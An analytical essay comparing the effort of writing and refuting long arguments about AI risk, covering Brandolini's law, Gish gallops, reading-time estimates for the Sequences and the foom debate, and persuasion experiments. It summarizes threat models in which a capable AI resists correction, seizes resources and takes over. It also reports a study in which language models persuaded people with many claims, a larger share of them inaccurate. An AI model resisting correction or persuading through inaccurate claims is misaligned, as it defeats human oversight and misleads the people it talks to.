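# The costs of writing and of refuting long informal arguments about AI risk

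## The claim that refuting costs more than asserting

Much of the public case that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe exists only as long informal arguments, and so does much of the case against. These are essays, books and sequences of linked blog posts, written in ordinary language, whose steps do not follow by formal derivation and which no single experiment could settle. A reader who asks how critics have replied to one will often hear that nobody has refuted it. That may be true and still be weaker evidence for the argument than it seems, because a thorough reply takes a lot of work and the people able to write one may have had little reason to do it.

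Those who expect catastrophe usually argue that developers are building systems that may come to outperform people at most kinds of thinking, and that training does not give developers precise control over the goals these systems end up with. A very capable system with the wrong goals, they argue, would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from correcting it, and humanity could then lose control of its future or die out. Those who think this unlikely reject one or more of these steps, often at similar length. Some argue that training does not produce stable, far-reaching goals, others that progress will run into physical bottlenecks, or that failures will show up early, while they are small enough for engineers to fix. Both camps are forecasting the behaviour of systems more capable than any that people have tested, and both rely heavily on analogy and extrapolation. An essay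 arguing that the risk is negligible can go unanswered for the same reasons as one arguing that doom is likely.

A refutation is a published objection that, if correct, removes the support an argument gives its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true. For example, a critic who shows that an argument's central analogy fails has refuted that argument, but AI may still turn out catastrophic, or harmless, for reasons unrelated to the argument. An argument has unrefuted status when nobody knows of a published refutation, even if some researchers have noticed a flaw and never written it up. How strongly this status suggests that the argument is sound depends on the argument's exposure, meaning the chance that somebody would by now have found any flaw, published it and got people to notice.

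Nobody keeps a record of which arguments have been refuted. Elliot Temple, who developed a philosophy of knowledge he calls Critical Fallibilism, has complained that users of LessWrong, a forum that carries much of the writing on AI risk, pay no attention to whether anyone has ever answered a given argument. His complaint was a hostile paraphrase of what users had told him, and he felt that they had ignored him. Still, votes and comments under a post are not a record of which objections succeeded. Someone who says that nobody has refuted an argument is normally relying on their memory of what they have read.

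### Brandolini's law

People often cite an adage to explain why an argument has not been refuted. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an amount of energy "an order of magnitude bigger than to produce it". He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and had then watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio attack each other on a political talk show. The adage became popular in 2014, after someone posted a photograph of Brandolini presenting it at a conference. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat had already complained in 1845 that his opponents could announce a half-truth in a few words, while he needed "long and dry dissertations" to show that it was incomplete.

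Nobody appears to have measured the factor of ten in Brandolini's law. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* calls the law a general observation rather than an empirical fact and offers a weaker version, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. The nearest thing to data is an anecdote from Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada. He said that a pineapple importer had taken 15 minutes to make a popular video about COVID-19 and that he had taken three days to check it. With eight-hour days, that is a ratio of 96 to 1, nearly ten times Brandolini's figure. But Yates included the time he spent on interviews, transcripts and writing a readable article, while for the importer he counted only the making of the video and not any time spent collecting the claims. It is also a single video, and one that Yates found irritating enough to spend three days on.

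The same selection affects most cases people cite for the law. Most nonsense convinces nobody and goes unanswered. People remember the nonsense that stuck, and claims that stick usually have support beyond their author's effort, such as readers' existing beliefs or a group with money at stake.

Some claims also take less effort to refute than to make. Mathematicians can quickly dismiss an obviously wrong proof of a famous open problem, even though it may have taken its author years. The food researcher Brian Wansink spent decades building up a body of work on eating habits, and his critics found many elementary statistical errors in it in far less time. Getting people in authority to act took them much more effort, and some of his conclusions had meanwhile become common belief. So the effort of refuting a claim depends on which steps are counted, and Brandolini did not specify them. A factor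 of ten is easy to believe if refuting includes changing the mind of everyone who accepted the claim, but there is little evidence for it if refuting means only finding the flaw and writing it down.

The adage also concerns bullshit, which people produce without regard for whether it is true. Effectiviology explains the asymmetry by saying that bullshit is usually easier to produce than to prove false. That comparison doesn't fit a long argument about AI very well. Its author usually believes it and may have spent months on it, and a critic can show that its evidence is weak without proving its conclusion false. For example, it would be close to impossible to prove that attractive parents are no more likely than others to have daughters, but it is fairly easy to show that the evidence offered for the idea is weak. A critic of an AI argument can do the same, at least where the argument makes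 clear what its evidence is.

### The time limit in a Gish gallop

A related idea is the "Gish gallop", the presentation of more weak points than an opponent can answer in the time or space available. The term comes from the public debates over evolution in the United States. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott, then director of the National Center for Science Education, coined it in July 1994, after the creationist Duane Gish. *Gish gallop* (2024), an entry on the history of the phrase, reproduces her account. In most of these debates, she wrote, the creationist could speak for 45 minutes or an hour, and the evolutionist had no hope of refuting so many errors within the format. She proposed a different format, with a few agreed topics and limited time.

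Scott's account depends on the limited time in a debate. When a newspaper columnist quoted her in 2023, as NCSE reported, she again said that the opponent cannot refute the material "in the time available", and she added that debate is a sport with different rules from those of logic and evidence. The evolutionist Kenneth Miller used the same tactic against Gish in a 1982 debate at the University of Arizona. The entry on the phrase also mentions a related tactic, squid ink, in which a speaker overwhelms the opponent with accurate and relevant information. In either case, the audience learns that one speaker ran out of time, but not much about who was right.

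Written arguments have no time limit, unlike debates on stage. The critic of a 300-page book may take ten years to reply and write 600 pages. If length still protects a text, it must do so for some other reason, and a case from 2010 suggests one. The physicist Greg Gbur applied Scott's term to a Conservapedia page that listed 24 supposed counterexamples to relativity. He thought the trick relied on most readers being swayed by the amount of "evidence" and not looking closely at the details. Gbur did look, apparently within about a day of the page's spread on Twitter, and judged all 24 points misleading, incoherent or dishonest. The page's length did not stop an expert from checking it, so if the length helped, it did so by persuading readers who were never going to check.

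A critic has limited attention. Someone who wants to object to a well-known AI argument has to read it, the earlier posts it builds on, and the replies that previous critics received, and has to learn a private vocabulary. The critic must do this before others will take an objection as informed, and before knowing whether there is a flaw to report. A physicist looking at bad physics has already done the equivalent work in training. Far fewer people have done it for the literature on AI catastrophe, and those who have are disproportionately people whom that literature persuaded.

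Readers also have limited attention. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), a paper on correcting misinformation on social media, argues that replies must match the scale and speed at which a falsehood spreads, and that a correction does nothing for people who believed the falsehood and never saw the correction. It does not estimate how much more work correcting takes. Its main example is fake news, which takes little work to produce because nobody has to do any reporting, so the parallel with a long essay is loose. A long essay on AI has comparatively few readers, and a reply on the same site can reach many of them in the week it appears. The reply is much less likely to reach someone who follows a link to the essay four years later. A complete reply to a long argument is also long, so a critic may have to choose between answering everything and writing something that people will finish. A long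 text is not necessarily a Gish gallop, and telling the two apart requires separate tests.

Long texts have meanwhile become easier to produce. Mint's *AI misinformation may have paradoxical consequences*, a column that first ran in *The Economist*, notes that text that once took hours to write now takes a few prompts. It cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI systems generated roughly half of the articles published on the internet in the preceding year. The columnist is concerned about fake news sites that imitate real newspapers, and about the loss of what economists call costly signals, marks of quality that are hard to fake because they take effort. Forty pages of orderly argument used to be a modest signal of this kind, but they no longer show that somebody cared enough to spend weeks on the question.

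### The claim that criticism is cheaper

Temple thinks Brandolini had it backwards. *Brandolini's Law*, a glossary entry summarising Temple's position, says that criticism is broadly easier than creation, because one decisive error refutes an idea, however much work went into it. On this view, people believe refuting is laborious because they treat an argument as a score. If every supporting point earns ten marks, the critic seems to need as many minus tens, and then a few more to push the total below zero. Temple rejects this scoring. He holds that a claim without reasons starts at the level of random noise, and that "Source?" is a complete reply to it. A claim with reasons, in his view, has a goal, a proposed solution and some reasoning that connects them, and a decisive error in any of these refutes the claim.

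Temple takes this logic from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. His 2026 post *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* uses Popper's example that a million black ravens do not prove that all ravens are black, while one white raven contradicts it. Temple calls an argument decisive when nobody can consistently accept the argument and reject its conclusion. He holds that decisive arguments against an idea are reasonably common, while decisive arguments for one are rare or do not exist. Similarly, an aeroplane with many good features can still crash because of a single mistake in the engine.

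The raven example, though, compares refuting a claim with proving it, whereas Brandolini compared refuting a claim with producing it. Anyone can write "all ravens are black" in a couple of seconds without proving it, but a critic still has to find a white one. Popper and Brandolini can therefore both be right, since proving a claim may take more effort than refuting it, and refuting it more effort than asserting it. Popper's logic doesn't determine how large either difference is.

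The difficulty of refuting a claim also depends on its form. "Every sufficiently capable AI system will resist being switched off" has the form of the raven statement, so one clear counterexample would refute it, if the two sides could agree on what counts as sufficiently capable. No number of obedient systems would refute "Some future system will escape its developers' control". Sceptics also make both kinds of claim. "No machine will ever want anything" is open to a single counterexample, while "engineers will find some fix in time" is not. When there is no counterexample, the critic has to understand the reasoning well enough to find fault with it. The glossary entry concedes that clear counterexamples are not always available, and that a liar who fabricates sources can create real research work for anyone who checks them.

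Asking for a source is a good answer to a bare assertion. Some steps in long arguments about AI are bare assertions, but the arguments usually give reasons, and often reply to the more obvious objections. A single error then refutes the argument only if it is in a load-bearing premise, a premise without which the argument no longer supports its conclusion. An argument with several independent routes to the same conclusion may have no such premise. Finding the load-bearing premises often requires a premise list, a set of numbered claims that together yield the conclusion. If the author never made one, the critic has to, and defenders may then disown it and say that the canonical text, the version they accept as the one to be judged, is a different essay.

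### Criticisms of criticisms

The main objection in the comments under Temple's post was that criticisms can themselves be criticized. To know that a criticism is decisive, the commenter wrote, one would have to know that nobody could ever counter it, which is much the same difficulty Temple found in proof. Single observations can be wrong, as with the Martian canals and cold fusion, and people can patch a theory to absorb an objection. When an observation contradicts a theory, the contradiction alone does not show which to give up, so a person still has to weigh the two.

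Temple answered that the commenter had misread his definition. It required only that the premises of a decisive argument, if accepted, rule something out, and the argument could still be revised. A buyer who needs four bedrooms can reject a house with three. The buyer may have miscounted, but the criticism settles the question, whereas a remark about the large garden does not. The commenter replied that this made decisiveness depend on where one sets the threshold, which was still a form of weighing.

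Temple seems to be right about the definition, and there is a real difference between the bedrooms and the garden. But the commenter's point matters more for how much work a refutation takes. A refutation removes an argument's support if it is correct, and a criticism can be decisive in Temple's sense and still be mistaken. A critic may need only a paragraph to state a criticism but much longer to show that it is correct, because defenders may say that the premise meant something else or repair it on the spot, and the critic has to respond each time. The defenders have to respond too, and by Temple's own reasoning they need to find only one error in the critic's last move. After the opening exchange, neither side has an obvious advantage, and the amount of work depends mostly on the number of rounds. Two people may finish quickly if they find a crux, a claim that would change a person's view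 of the conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Temple himself remarked in the post that a discussion can be easier than an article, since he has to deal with one person's concerns instead of everybody's, which a critic who publishes a refutation for general readers cannot do.

The thread under his post is a small example. It began with an objection of a few sentences and moved on to induction, the weighting of evidence, the definition of simplicity and the learning abilities of simple organisms, until the commenter said he had no further interest in engaging. Another reader then brought up epistemic learned helplessness, the habit of declining to act on arguments one cannot judge, because false ones can be just as convincing. This reader thought that in most cases decisive arguments should not work on rational people at all. Neither Temple nor his first critic had conceded the original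 point.

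## Estimating what an argument cost to write and would cost to answer

A critic of a long argument first has to read it and learn its vocabulary, but most of the work comes after that. The critic then has to reconstruct the argument as premises and a conclusion, check the premises, write up any errors, and answer the replies. Reading time depends on length, but the rest of the work depends on other features of the text, so two arguments of the same length can take very different amounts of work to answer.

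### The steps of a critic's work

Reading time is the only part of the work that a critic can estimate beforehand with much confidence. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between about 175 and 300. A critic will usually be slower, since looking for mistakes means stopping and rereading. *Critically engaging with long articles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises readers who have seen no errors so far to keep reading rather than assume that the text is wrong anyway. A critic who follows this advice and finds no errors will have read the whole text and have nothing to publish.

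The time and effort needed to learn the vocabulary depend on how many terms the author uses in a private sense, and ordinary words cause the most trouble. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to expect catastrophe from AI, argued on a blog about "foom", their name for a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it takes over the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). In an early post Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for an AI's final values and behaviour, so a mind far more powerful than any other could still be friendly. He added that if Hanson had really misunderstood this, it would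 show "very little familiarity with my positions". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. An outsider who made the same mistake in a published critique could not have corrected it so easily, and defenders would have had a reason to stop reading.

An argument takes more work to reconstruct the more scattered it is and the more versions of it exist. In the foom debate, Hanson's post *What Core Argument?* opens the concluding part, after 52 chapters and nearly 400 pages. *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (Haggstrom 2013) describes how critics can go wrong by answering the wrong version. In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, started from the fact that computing speed doubles every two years. He argued that once AIs running on those computers do the research, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, then six months, then three, so speed would become infinite after four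 years. Haggstrom, a statistician, often used this argument to introduce the idea of an intelligence explosion but came to see this as a mistake. An intelligent layperson can easily find good objections to the argument and wrongly conclude that they have refuted the whole idea. By 2008 Yudkowsky had distanced himself from the argument and expected better software to matter more than faster hardware.

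How long a premise takes to check depends on what kind of claim it is. It's easy to look up whether a small team has ever taken over an industry by building tools that helped it build better tools. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose group pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s, and who lost most of his funding a few years later. It is much harder to check whether that history tells us anything about an AI that improves itself. Haggstrom tried to do so by supposing that writing makes up about 2% of the work of research, while an AI's own thinking might make up 90%. A perfect word processor would then speed up research by about 2%, and an AI that thought instantly would speed it up tenfold, with the remaining 10% of the work preventing any further speedup. The AI might find ways to speed up that remainder too, but then Haggstrom could not see why the same reasoning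 would not apply to word processors. He was unsure whether Yudkowsky had answered this. After reading a 730-page book that included a 56-page summary, he wrote that he didn't know which debater was right.

The effort of writing a critique depends mainly on how much of the argument the critic has to restate for readers who don't know it. The effort of answering replies has no obvious upper limit. In late 2021 MIRI's researchers held long chatroom discussions with researchers from other groups. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who took part in several, commented afterwards in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* that continuing to debate Yudkowsky's worldview would probably run into the same disagreements about high-level abstractions. He thought it would be more productive to inhabit that worldview deeply enough to rederive its conclusions. After many hours of replies, he was in effect recommending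 a return to reconstructing the argument.

### Reading hours for three long texts

Yudkowsky's best-known body of writing is the Sequences, a set of linked blog posts on reasoning, science, ethics and artificial intelligence. In *Rationality*, the post that announced an edited book version, Bensinger (2015) counted 333 essays in 26 sequences, and a comment under the post gave the length as approximately 600,000 words. Reading that many words takes 42 hours at Brysbaert's average speed, or 33 to 57 hours across the usual range of speeds. The original posts were longer in total. One count of 702 of them came to about 918,000 words, which would take 64 hours to read at the average speed.

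The text of the foom debate fills 714 pages before the bibliography. With its notes and web links it runs to about 1.19 million characters, which suggests roughly 200,000 words. The 2008 posts take up a little over 400 of those pages. Most of the rest is a transcript of a 2011 live debate, a summary, and a technical report Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. A critic could read the summary in about an hour. Haggstrom called it competent and fair, but neither debater wrote it, and either could say that it leaves out what matters.

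There is no similar word count for the 2021 conversations, but there is an audio version. Barnett (2025), in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists three episodes totaling five hours. Rephonic's *2021 MIRI Conversations*, an entry in a podcast directory, lists 13 episodes. If the three are typical in length, the whole series lasts nearly 22 hours. A narrator who speaks 150 to 180 words a minute would read 195,000 to 235,000 words in that time. The three are the last in the series, and one is much longer than the other two, so this estimate could be quite inaccurate.

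| Text | Approximate length | Hours at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* | 600,000 words | 42 |
| The AI-Foom debate, whole book | 200,000 words | 14 |
| The AI-Foom debate, 2008 posts only | 115,000 words | 8 |
| The 2021 MIRI conversations | 195,000 to 235,000 words | 14 to 16 |

Reading all three in full takes about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks, not counting notes or rereading. The texts also refer to one another. MIRI's index page for the conversations lists the Sequences as background material, along with two other books and further reading. The transcripts are, in MIRI's description, "deliberately highly unedited and raw". This shows readers how the participants argued and saved MIRI the work of editing, but each reader has to find the main line of argument alone. One person who commented while the discussions were still going on thought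 they needed heavy distillation before publication.

### "Read the Sequences"

Critics on LessWrong have often been told to read the Sequences before arguing, which one critic of the forum joked was its way of telling people to get lost. LessWrong's *How can we think better on purpose?* recommends the collection to all users and acknowledges that there are "a lot of concepts to learn". The advice takes a few seconds to type and 42 hours to follow, a far larger ratio than Brandolini had in mind.

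There is a reasonable case for asking critics to read the earlier essays first, though. Many of the essays depend on earlier ones, and somebody who has skipped those may attack a position that nobody holds, as with the 1996 argument about computing speed. Defenders get tired of explaining the same concept to each newcomer, and every field refers people to its textbooks. *Read the Sequences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that newcomers who had read little of this material often wrote it off as weird or unimportant. The post calls this a big mistake and points to people doing valuable work whose interest began with these writings. That is a good reason to read them, but a weaker reason to dismiss an objection from someone who hasn't. The texts appealed to the people the post mentions, and readers who gave up after ten essays would probably describe the texts differently.

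A textbook, however, has an order and defines its terms. According to Bensinger, one of the most common complaints about the old Sequences was that they had no default order and were structured more like "a complicated, looping web" than a line. The book put them in order, but a reader complained under his post that an essay about 15% of the way through relied on probability distributions, which nothing before it had mentioned, and that some links pointed to later chapters.

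Much of the collection also has little bearing on any particular objection. One of the 26 sequences is about quantum physics, which a critic who doubts that AI systems will seek power has no obvious need to read. One LessWrong user had read about a fifth of the material, mainly the central essays, and reported recognising every idea that people referred to in discussions. LessWrong offers a selection of 50 essays, estimated to take eight hours to read. Another user, writing in *Reading the Sequences before starting to post*, read the whole collection and gained few new beliefs but a good knowledge of the local jargon and reference points. This user could follow a friend's explanation of quantum mechanics from his hand movements alone, having seen the diagrams he was trying to draw. If that experience is common, much of what a critic gains from those 42 hours is the ability to sound like an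 insider. That has some value, since defenders do listen for it, but the critic's objection may be no better than before.

A defender who knows the texts well can do much better by naming the one essay that answers the objection and summarizing its answer in a sentence. The essays average about 1,800 words, so the critic can read one in eight minutes, and may need a few more for an earlier essay that it depends on. If several well-read defenders cannot name such an essay, the collection may not contain an answer.

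### Necessary premises and separate arguments

The critic's work also depends on how the premises fit together. Suppose an argument needs all ten of its premises and exactly one is false. A critic who checks them in random order is equally likely to reach the false one at any position from first to tenth, so finding it takes 5.5 checks on average. In general, finding the first of *k* false premises among *n* necessary ones takes an average of (*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1) checks in random order. With two false premises among ten, that is fewer than four.

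This calculation assumes that the argument has a flaw, which a critic cannot know in advance. If the argument is sound, the critic makes all ten checks and has no refutation to publish. If the argument is equally likely to contain one flaw or none, an attempt takes 7.75 checks on average, and only half of all attempts succeed, so each refutation takes an average of 15.5 checks. A critic can save time by starting with the premises that offer the best chance of a flaw per hour of checking, instead of checking in random order. For example, a premise with a 10% chance of being false that takes two hours to check should come before one with a 30% chance that takes twenty.

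Refuting the case for a conclusion takes much more work when an author gives several arguments and each would be enough by itself. If there are three, the critic has to refute them all. If each has ten necessary premises, one of them flawed, finding the three flaws takes 16.5 checks on average. A critic who has an even chance of refuting each argument, independently of the others, has one chance in eight of refuting all three. If one of the arguments is sound, the conclusion will still be supported however much work the critic does, and the critic may refute the other two before discovering this.

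People on both sides of the debate about AI sometimes offer several independent arguments. The usual case for catastrophe is mostly a chain of steps, so a critic only has to refute one step. Many sceptics give several reasons for expecting things to go well. If any one of these would be enough, anyone refuting the sceptic has to answer all of them, which is the larger job. The critic has the larger job when the person who expects catastrophe describes several routes to it and says that blocking one leaves the others open.

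Arguments that an author presents as separate often share a premise, and finding that premise can save a critic most of the work. Different routes to an AI catastrophe may all assume that AI systems will come to outperform people at planning. A sceptic who expects physical bottlenecks and one who expects early, fixable failures both assume that progress will be gradual, which is much of what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. If the shared premise fails, every argument that needs it fails too, so the critic has to find only one flaw. It can therefore be worth spending a day or two reconstructing the arguments before checking them.

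### Brandolini's ratio for a book-length case

Yudkowsky wrote roughly a post a day for two years, or about 730 posts. At two to four hours each, they took 1,460 to 2,920 hours to write, not counting the years of thought behind them. If refuting the posts took ten times as much effort as writing them, it would take 14,600 to 29,200 hours, or seven to fifteen years of full-time work, which is far longer than any critic needs.

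The table gives estimated hours for a critic who learns the background and then answers Yudkowsky's side of the foom debate. The reading hours are based on the lengths above, and the other figures are guesses with wide ranges.

| Step | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the book | 14 | 28 | average speed, or half of it |
| Learning the background | 8 | 42 | 50 selected essays, or all of *Rationality* |
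| Reconstructing the argument | 10 | 40 | about a day, or a working week |
| Checking ten premises | 20 | 80 | two hours each, or eight |
| Writing the reply | 15 | 40 | two days, or a working week |
| Answering defenders | 5 | 50 | an evening, or several weeks of evenings |
| Total | 72 | 280 | |

The critic's total is between a fortieth and a fifth of the time the Sequences took to write. Because the critic is answering only one debate, it may be fairer to leave out those two years of posts and count only Yudkowsky's part of the book. He wrote about 400 of its 714 pages, or around 113,000 words, which would have taken 170 to 350 hours at the same pace. Even the critic's highest total, including the background reading, is only about 1.6 times the lowest of these figures. The guesses would have to be wrong by a factor of six for the ratio to reach ten to one. Many critics working separately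 could reach that ratio together, because each has to repeat the preparation, while the author wrote the text once. But it would take at least 50 such critics to match ten times the effort behind the Sequences, and probably no long argument about AI has had that many who went through every step.

The original ratio can still hold for a list of quick assertions. Someone may need twenty minutes to type twenty one-sentence reasons why AI will kill everyone, or why it never could, and a language model needs less than a minute. If checking each reason takes half an hour, a full answer takes ten hours, thirty times as long as the person took to write the list. A specialist who needs five minutes for each reason would take five times as long as the writer. Nearly all of the time spent answering goes to checking, since there is little to read and hardly any reasoning to reconstruct.

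For the long texts, the critic's difficulty has more to do with reward. Yudkowsky had readers from the start, and the posts became recommended reading for a community. In the preface to the book, which *Rationality* quotes, he said he could see a large number of things he had done completely wrong and was fine with that. A critic gets nothing for the first fifty hours or so, and may get nothing afterwards if the argument turns out to be sound or the flaw minor. If one attempt in four produces an objection that survives the replies, a successful refutation takes an expected 290 to 1,120 hours, and most people who could do the work have better uses for that time.

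Critics can get little in return for their work, as Haggstrom's review shows. He had read the whole book and raised a specific objection about feedback loops that he thought Yudkowsky might not have answered. Nobody took it up in the comments that remain under his post, which are a note from the book's editor, an anonymous reader's complaint that all this gloom was making Haggstrom's life a misery, and Haggstrom's reply that it was not. Defenders had little reason to argue with him, though, because he was reviewing the book and on the whole leaned towards Yudkowsky's side.

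## Telling a Gish gallop from an argument that needs its length

Some texts take a long time to answer because the case needs many steps, and others because the author has put in a lot of points. A debate audience can hardly tell these apart, but a reader can go back and check. The first of the four questions below can be settled from the text alone, while the last takes an exchange with the author or a defender. The answers do not show whether the conclusion is true, since a Gish gallop can have a true conclusion and a careful argument can contain a mistake.

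### Do the points depend on each other?

A quick check is to delete a point from the middle and see whether a later point loses its support. For example, the claim that a very capable AI would resist correction relies on the earlier claim that it would have goals of its own. The points in a gallop don't rely on each other in this way. Someone could shuffle the 24 supposed counterexamples to relativity that Gbur answered, or drop half of them, and the list would work much as before.

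This check can count against good evidence. Doctors and historians often base a conclusion on many separate observations, none of them decisive, because the observations would be unlikely to all support the conclusion if it were false. Such a case also holds if any one observation is removed. The reader then has to ask whether the observations come from different sources or could all be wrong for the same reason.

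An author can also make steps depend on each other by splitting one guess into many. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives the example of someone who says that to survive the next hundred years of superintelligent AI, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. If that person guesses a 99% chance of surviving each year, the chance of surviving all hundred is only 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. The steps do depend on each other, but the person knows nothing in particular about 2093. Harms was criticising a sceptic who had multiplied several stages together to get a low probability of doom, and his example shows that the same method can produce a high one.

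### Will the author name the load-bearing premises?

An author who knows the argument well can usually name the premises it depends on. This takes a few minutes and can save a critic much of the 10 to 40 hours that reconstructing a book-length case might take. The introduction or a summary may already list these premises, and if not, a reader can ask. An author who replies that everything matters, or that the critic has to see the whole picture, hasn't helped the critic decide where to start.

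An evasive author can pass this test by naming only the premises that nobody disputes. Most arguments for catastrophe depend on the premise that AI systems may come to outperform people, but many sceptics accept that and doubt the later steps. An honest author can also fail the test, because a view formed over years of work on a problem may rest on hundreds of small disappointments, no single one of which is decisive. A text defending such a view isn't a gallop, but it is closer to expert testimony than to an argument, and a reader should judge it partly by how good the expert's earlier judgements were.

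### Does the conclusion move when a point falls?

If a critic shows that one point is wrong and the author agrees, the author should become somewhat less confident in the conclusion or be able to explain why not. In a gallop, the author drops the point, stays just as confident, and brings up another. It helps to ask beforehand how much the author's confidence would fall if a given point were false, because afterwards it is tempting to say that the point never mattered.

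An author with several independent arguments for a conclusion can seem evasive without being so. If the author thinks AI could cause a catastrophe in three independent ways, each with a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 49%. Ruling out one lowers the total to 36%, and ruling out two lowers it to 20%. If each had a 90% chance, ruling out one would only lower the total from 99.9% to 99%. The author could concede that argument entirely and truthfully say that almost nothing had changed. A critic who had spent a week working on it could easily mistake this for a gallop, since refuting several sufficient arguments takes much more work than refuting one.

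An argument may need its length because it offers several routes to its conclusion. Each route runs all the way from premises to conclusion, so it would support the conclusion even if the others failed, whereas the points in a Gish gallop are often fragments that wouldn't be enough individually even if true. The author can also list the routes before the critic starts, so that each successful refutation shortens the list. The author may think of a fourth route only after the third is refuted, but a critic has good reason to stop after the sixth. The routes also have to be independent. If they share a premise and a critic refutes it, the author's confidence should fall a long way.

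### Is there a canonical text?

Defenders sometimes answer an objection to one text by saying that another text makes the argument better. This is often true, and a critic who has read only a popular summary should expect to hear it. The referral is useful if the defender names the text and the passage and explains in a sentence how it answers the objection. If the defender instead refers the critic two or three times to "the literature" or to everything an author has written, the critic can fairly ask which version the defender is willing to have judged.

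Large fields often have no canonical text, so the lack of one doesn't show that an argument is a Gish gallop. Biologists don't judge the theory of evolution by any single book, and the theory is no weaker for it. When hundreds of people reach a similar conclusion for somewhat different reasons, none of them can choose a text for the rest. A fixed text doesn't rule out a gallop either, since 24 bad points can fit on a single page that is easy to identify and quote.

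### Experiments on number and quality

Few readers ask these questions of everything they read, and people who are not thinking hard about a message may use its length as a sign of its quality. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published experiments that varied the number and quality of arguments in a message. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, report that people who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. They suggest that people may learn from experience that strong messages tend to be longer, and so infer that a longer message is stronger.

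Petty and Cacioppo made this part of a general theory in a 1986 chapter, *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. People who are willing and able to think about a message judge it mainly by its arguments. When they lack the motivation or ability, cues such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments matter more. In lecture slides, Petty (2020) says that people who are thinking little might count the items of information without evaluating them.

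The results for people who care about an issue are less clear. Earlier research suggested that for them, the effect of adding arguments depends on the arguments' quality. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* tested this on students, and made some of them care by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. It again compared nine arguments with three, and found no significant main effect on any measure. The arguments were of moderate quality, so we can't infer much from the experiment about the effect of adding clearly good or clearly bad ones.

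Petty and Cacioppo's definition of quality is also a problem. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) points out that they called a message strong if people told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if the thoughts were mostly unfavourable. It is hardly surprising, then, that people who think carefully prefer strong messages. The experiments do not show that careful readers would notice a subtle mistake in an argument that sounds good, which is the skill someone needs when reading a long case about AI.

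A much larger set of experiments counted factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position as a percentage before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final views with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, moral appeals and presenting plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

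The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the conditions. Claims were also less accurate in the most persuasive versions. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, versus averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

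This does not establish that a gallop works, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from everything else. A model told to present evidence may also choose better evidence or explain it more clearly. After allowing for the total number of claims, they found that persuasion did not increase with the number of inaccurate ones. A model told to make things up was also no more persuasive than one given the ordinary instruction to use information, but this is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The safest reading is that the amount of information influenced participants and that they did not discount it much for being wrong, probably because they couldn't tell.

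A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), has similar results. When researchers limited how much the AI could write, it became about as persuasive as the human experts. Humans who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive, so the effect does not seem to be limited to AI.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to readers of long arguments about AI. The participants in the 2025 experiments were online workers, who talked for an average of nine minutes about a subject they had not chosen. Someone who reads an essay on AI catastrophe to the end has usually chosen it and cares about the answer, so they should pay more attention to the quality of its arguments. But Petty and Cacioppo note that even a highly motivated person may have to rely on simple cues if they can't evaluate the content. A worried newcomer who has never trained a neural network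 may be in this position, and may be more impressed by thirty reasons than by three.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message from the same models, and found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than the message. Those figures imply that the message moved opinion by about seven points, which is still a lot, but it was far shorter than a book. The claims they counted were also ones that a fact-checker could look up. Many long arguments about AI contain few such claims and rely on analogies, so the findings apply more directly to lists of alarming incidents, or of failed predictions by people who feared AI, than to a chain of abstract reasoning. I have found no comparable experiment with readers of AI-risk essays.

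### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods will end up with preferences its makers did not intend and will kill everyone in pursuing them. They add that engineers will have only one chance to get this right, because a sufficiently powerful AI that turns out badly will not let anyone correct it.

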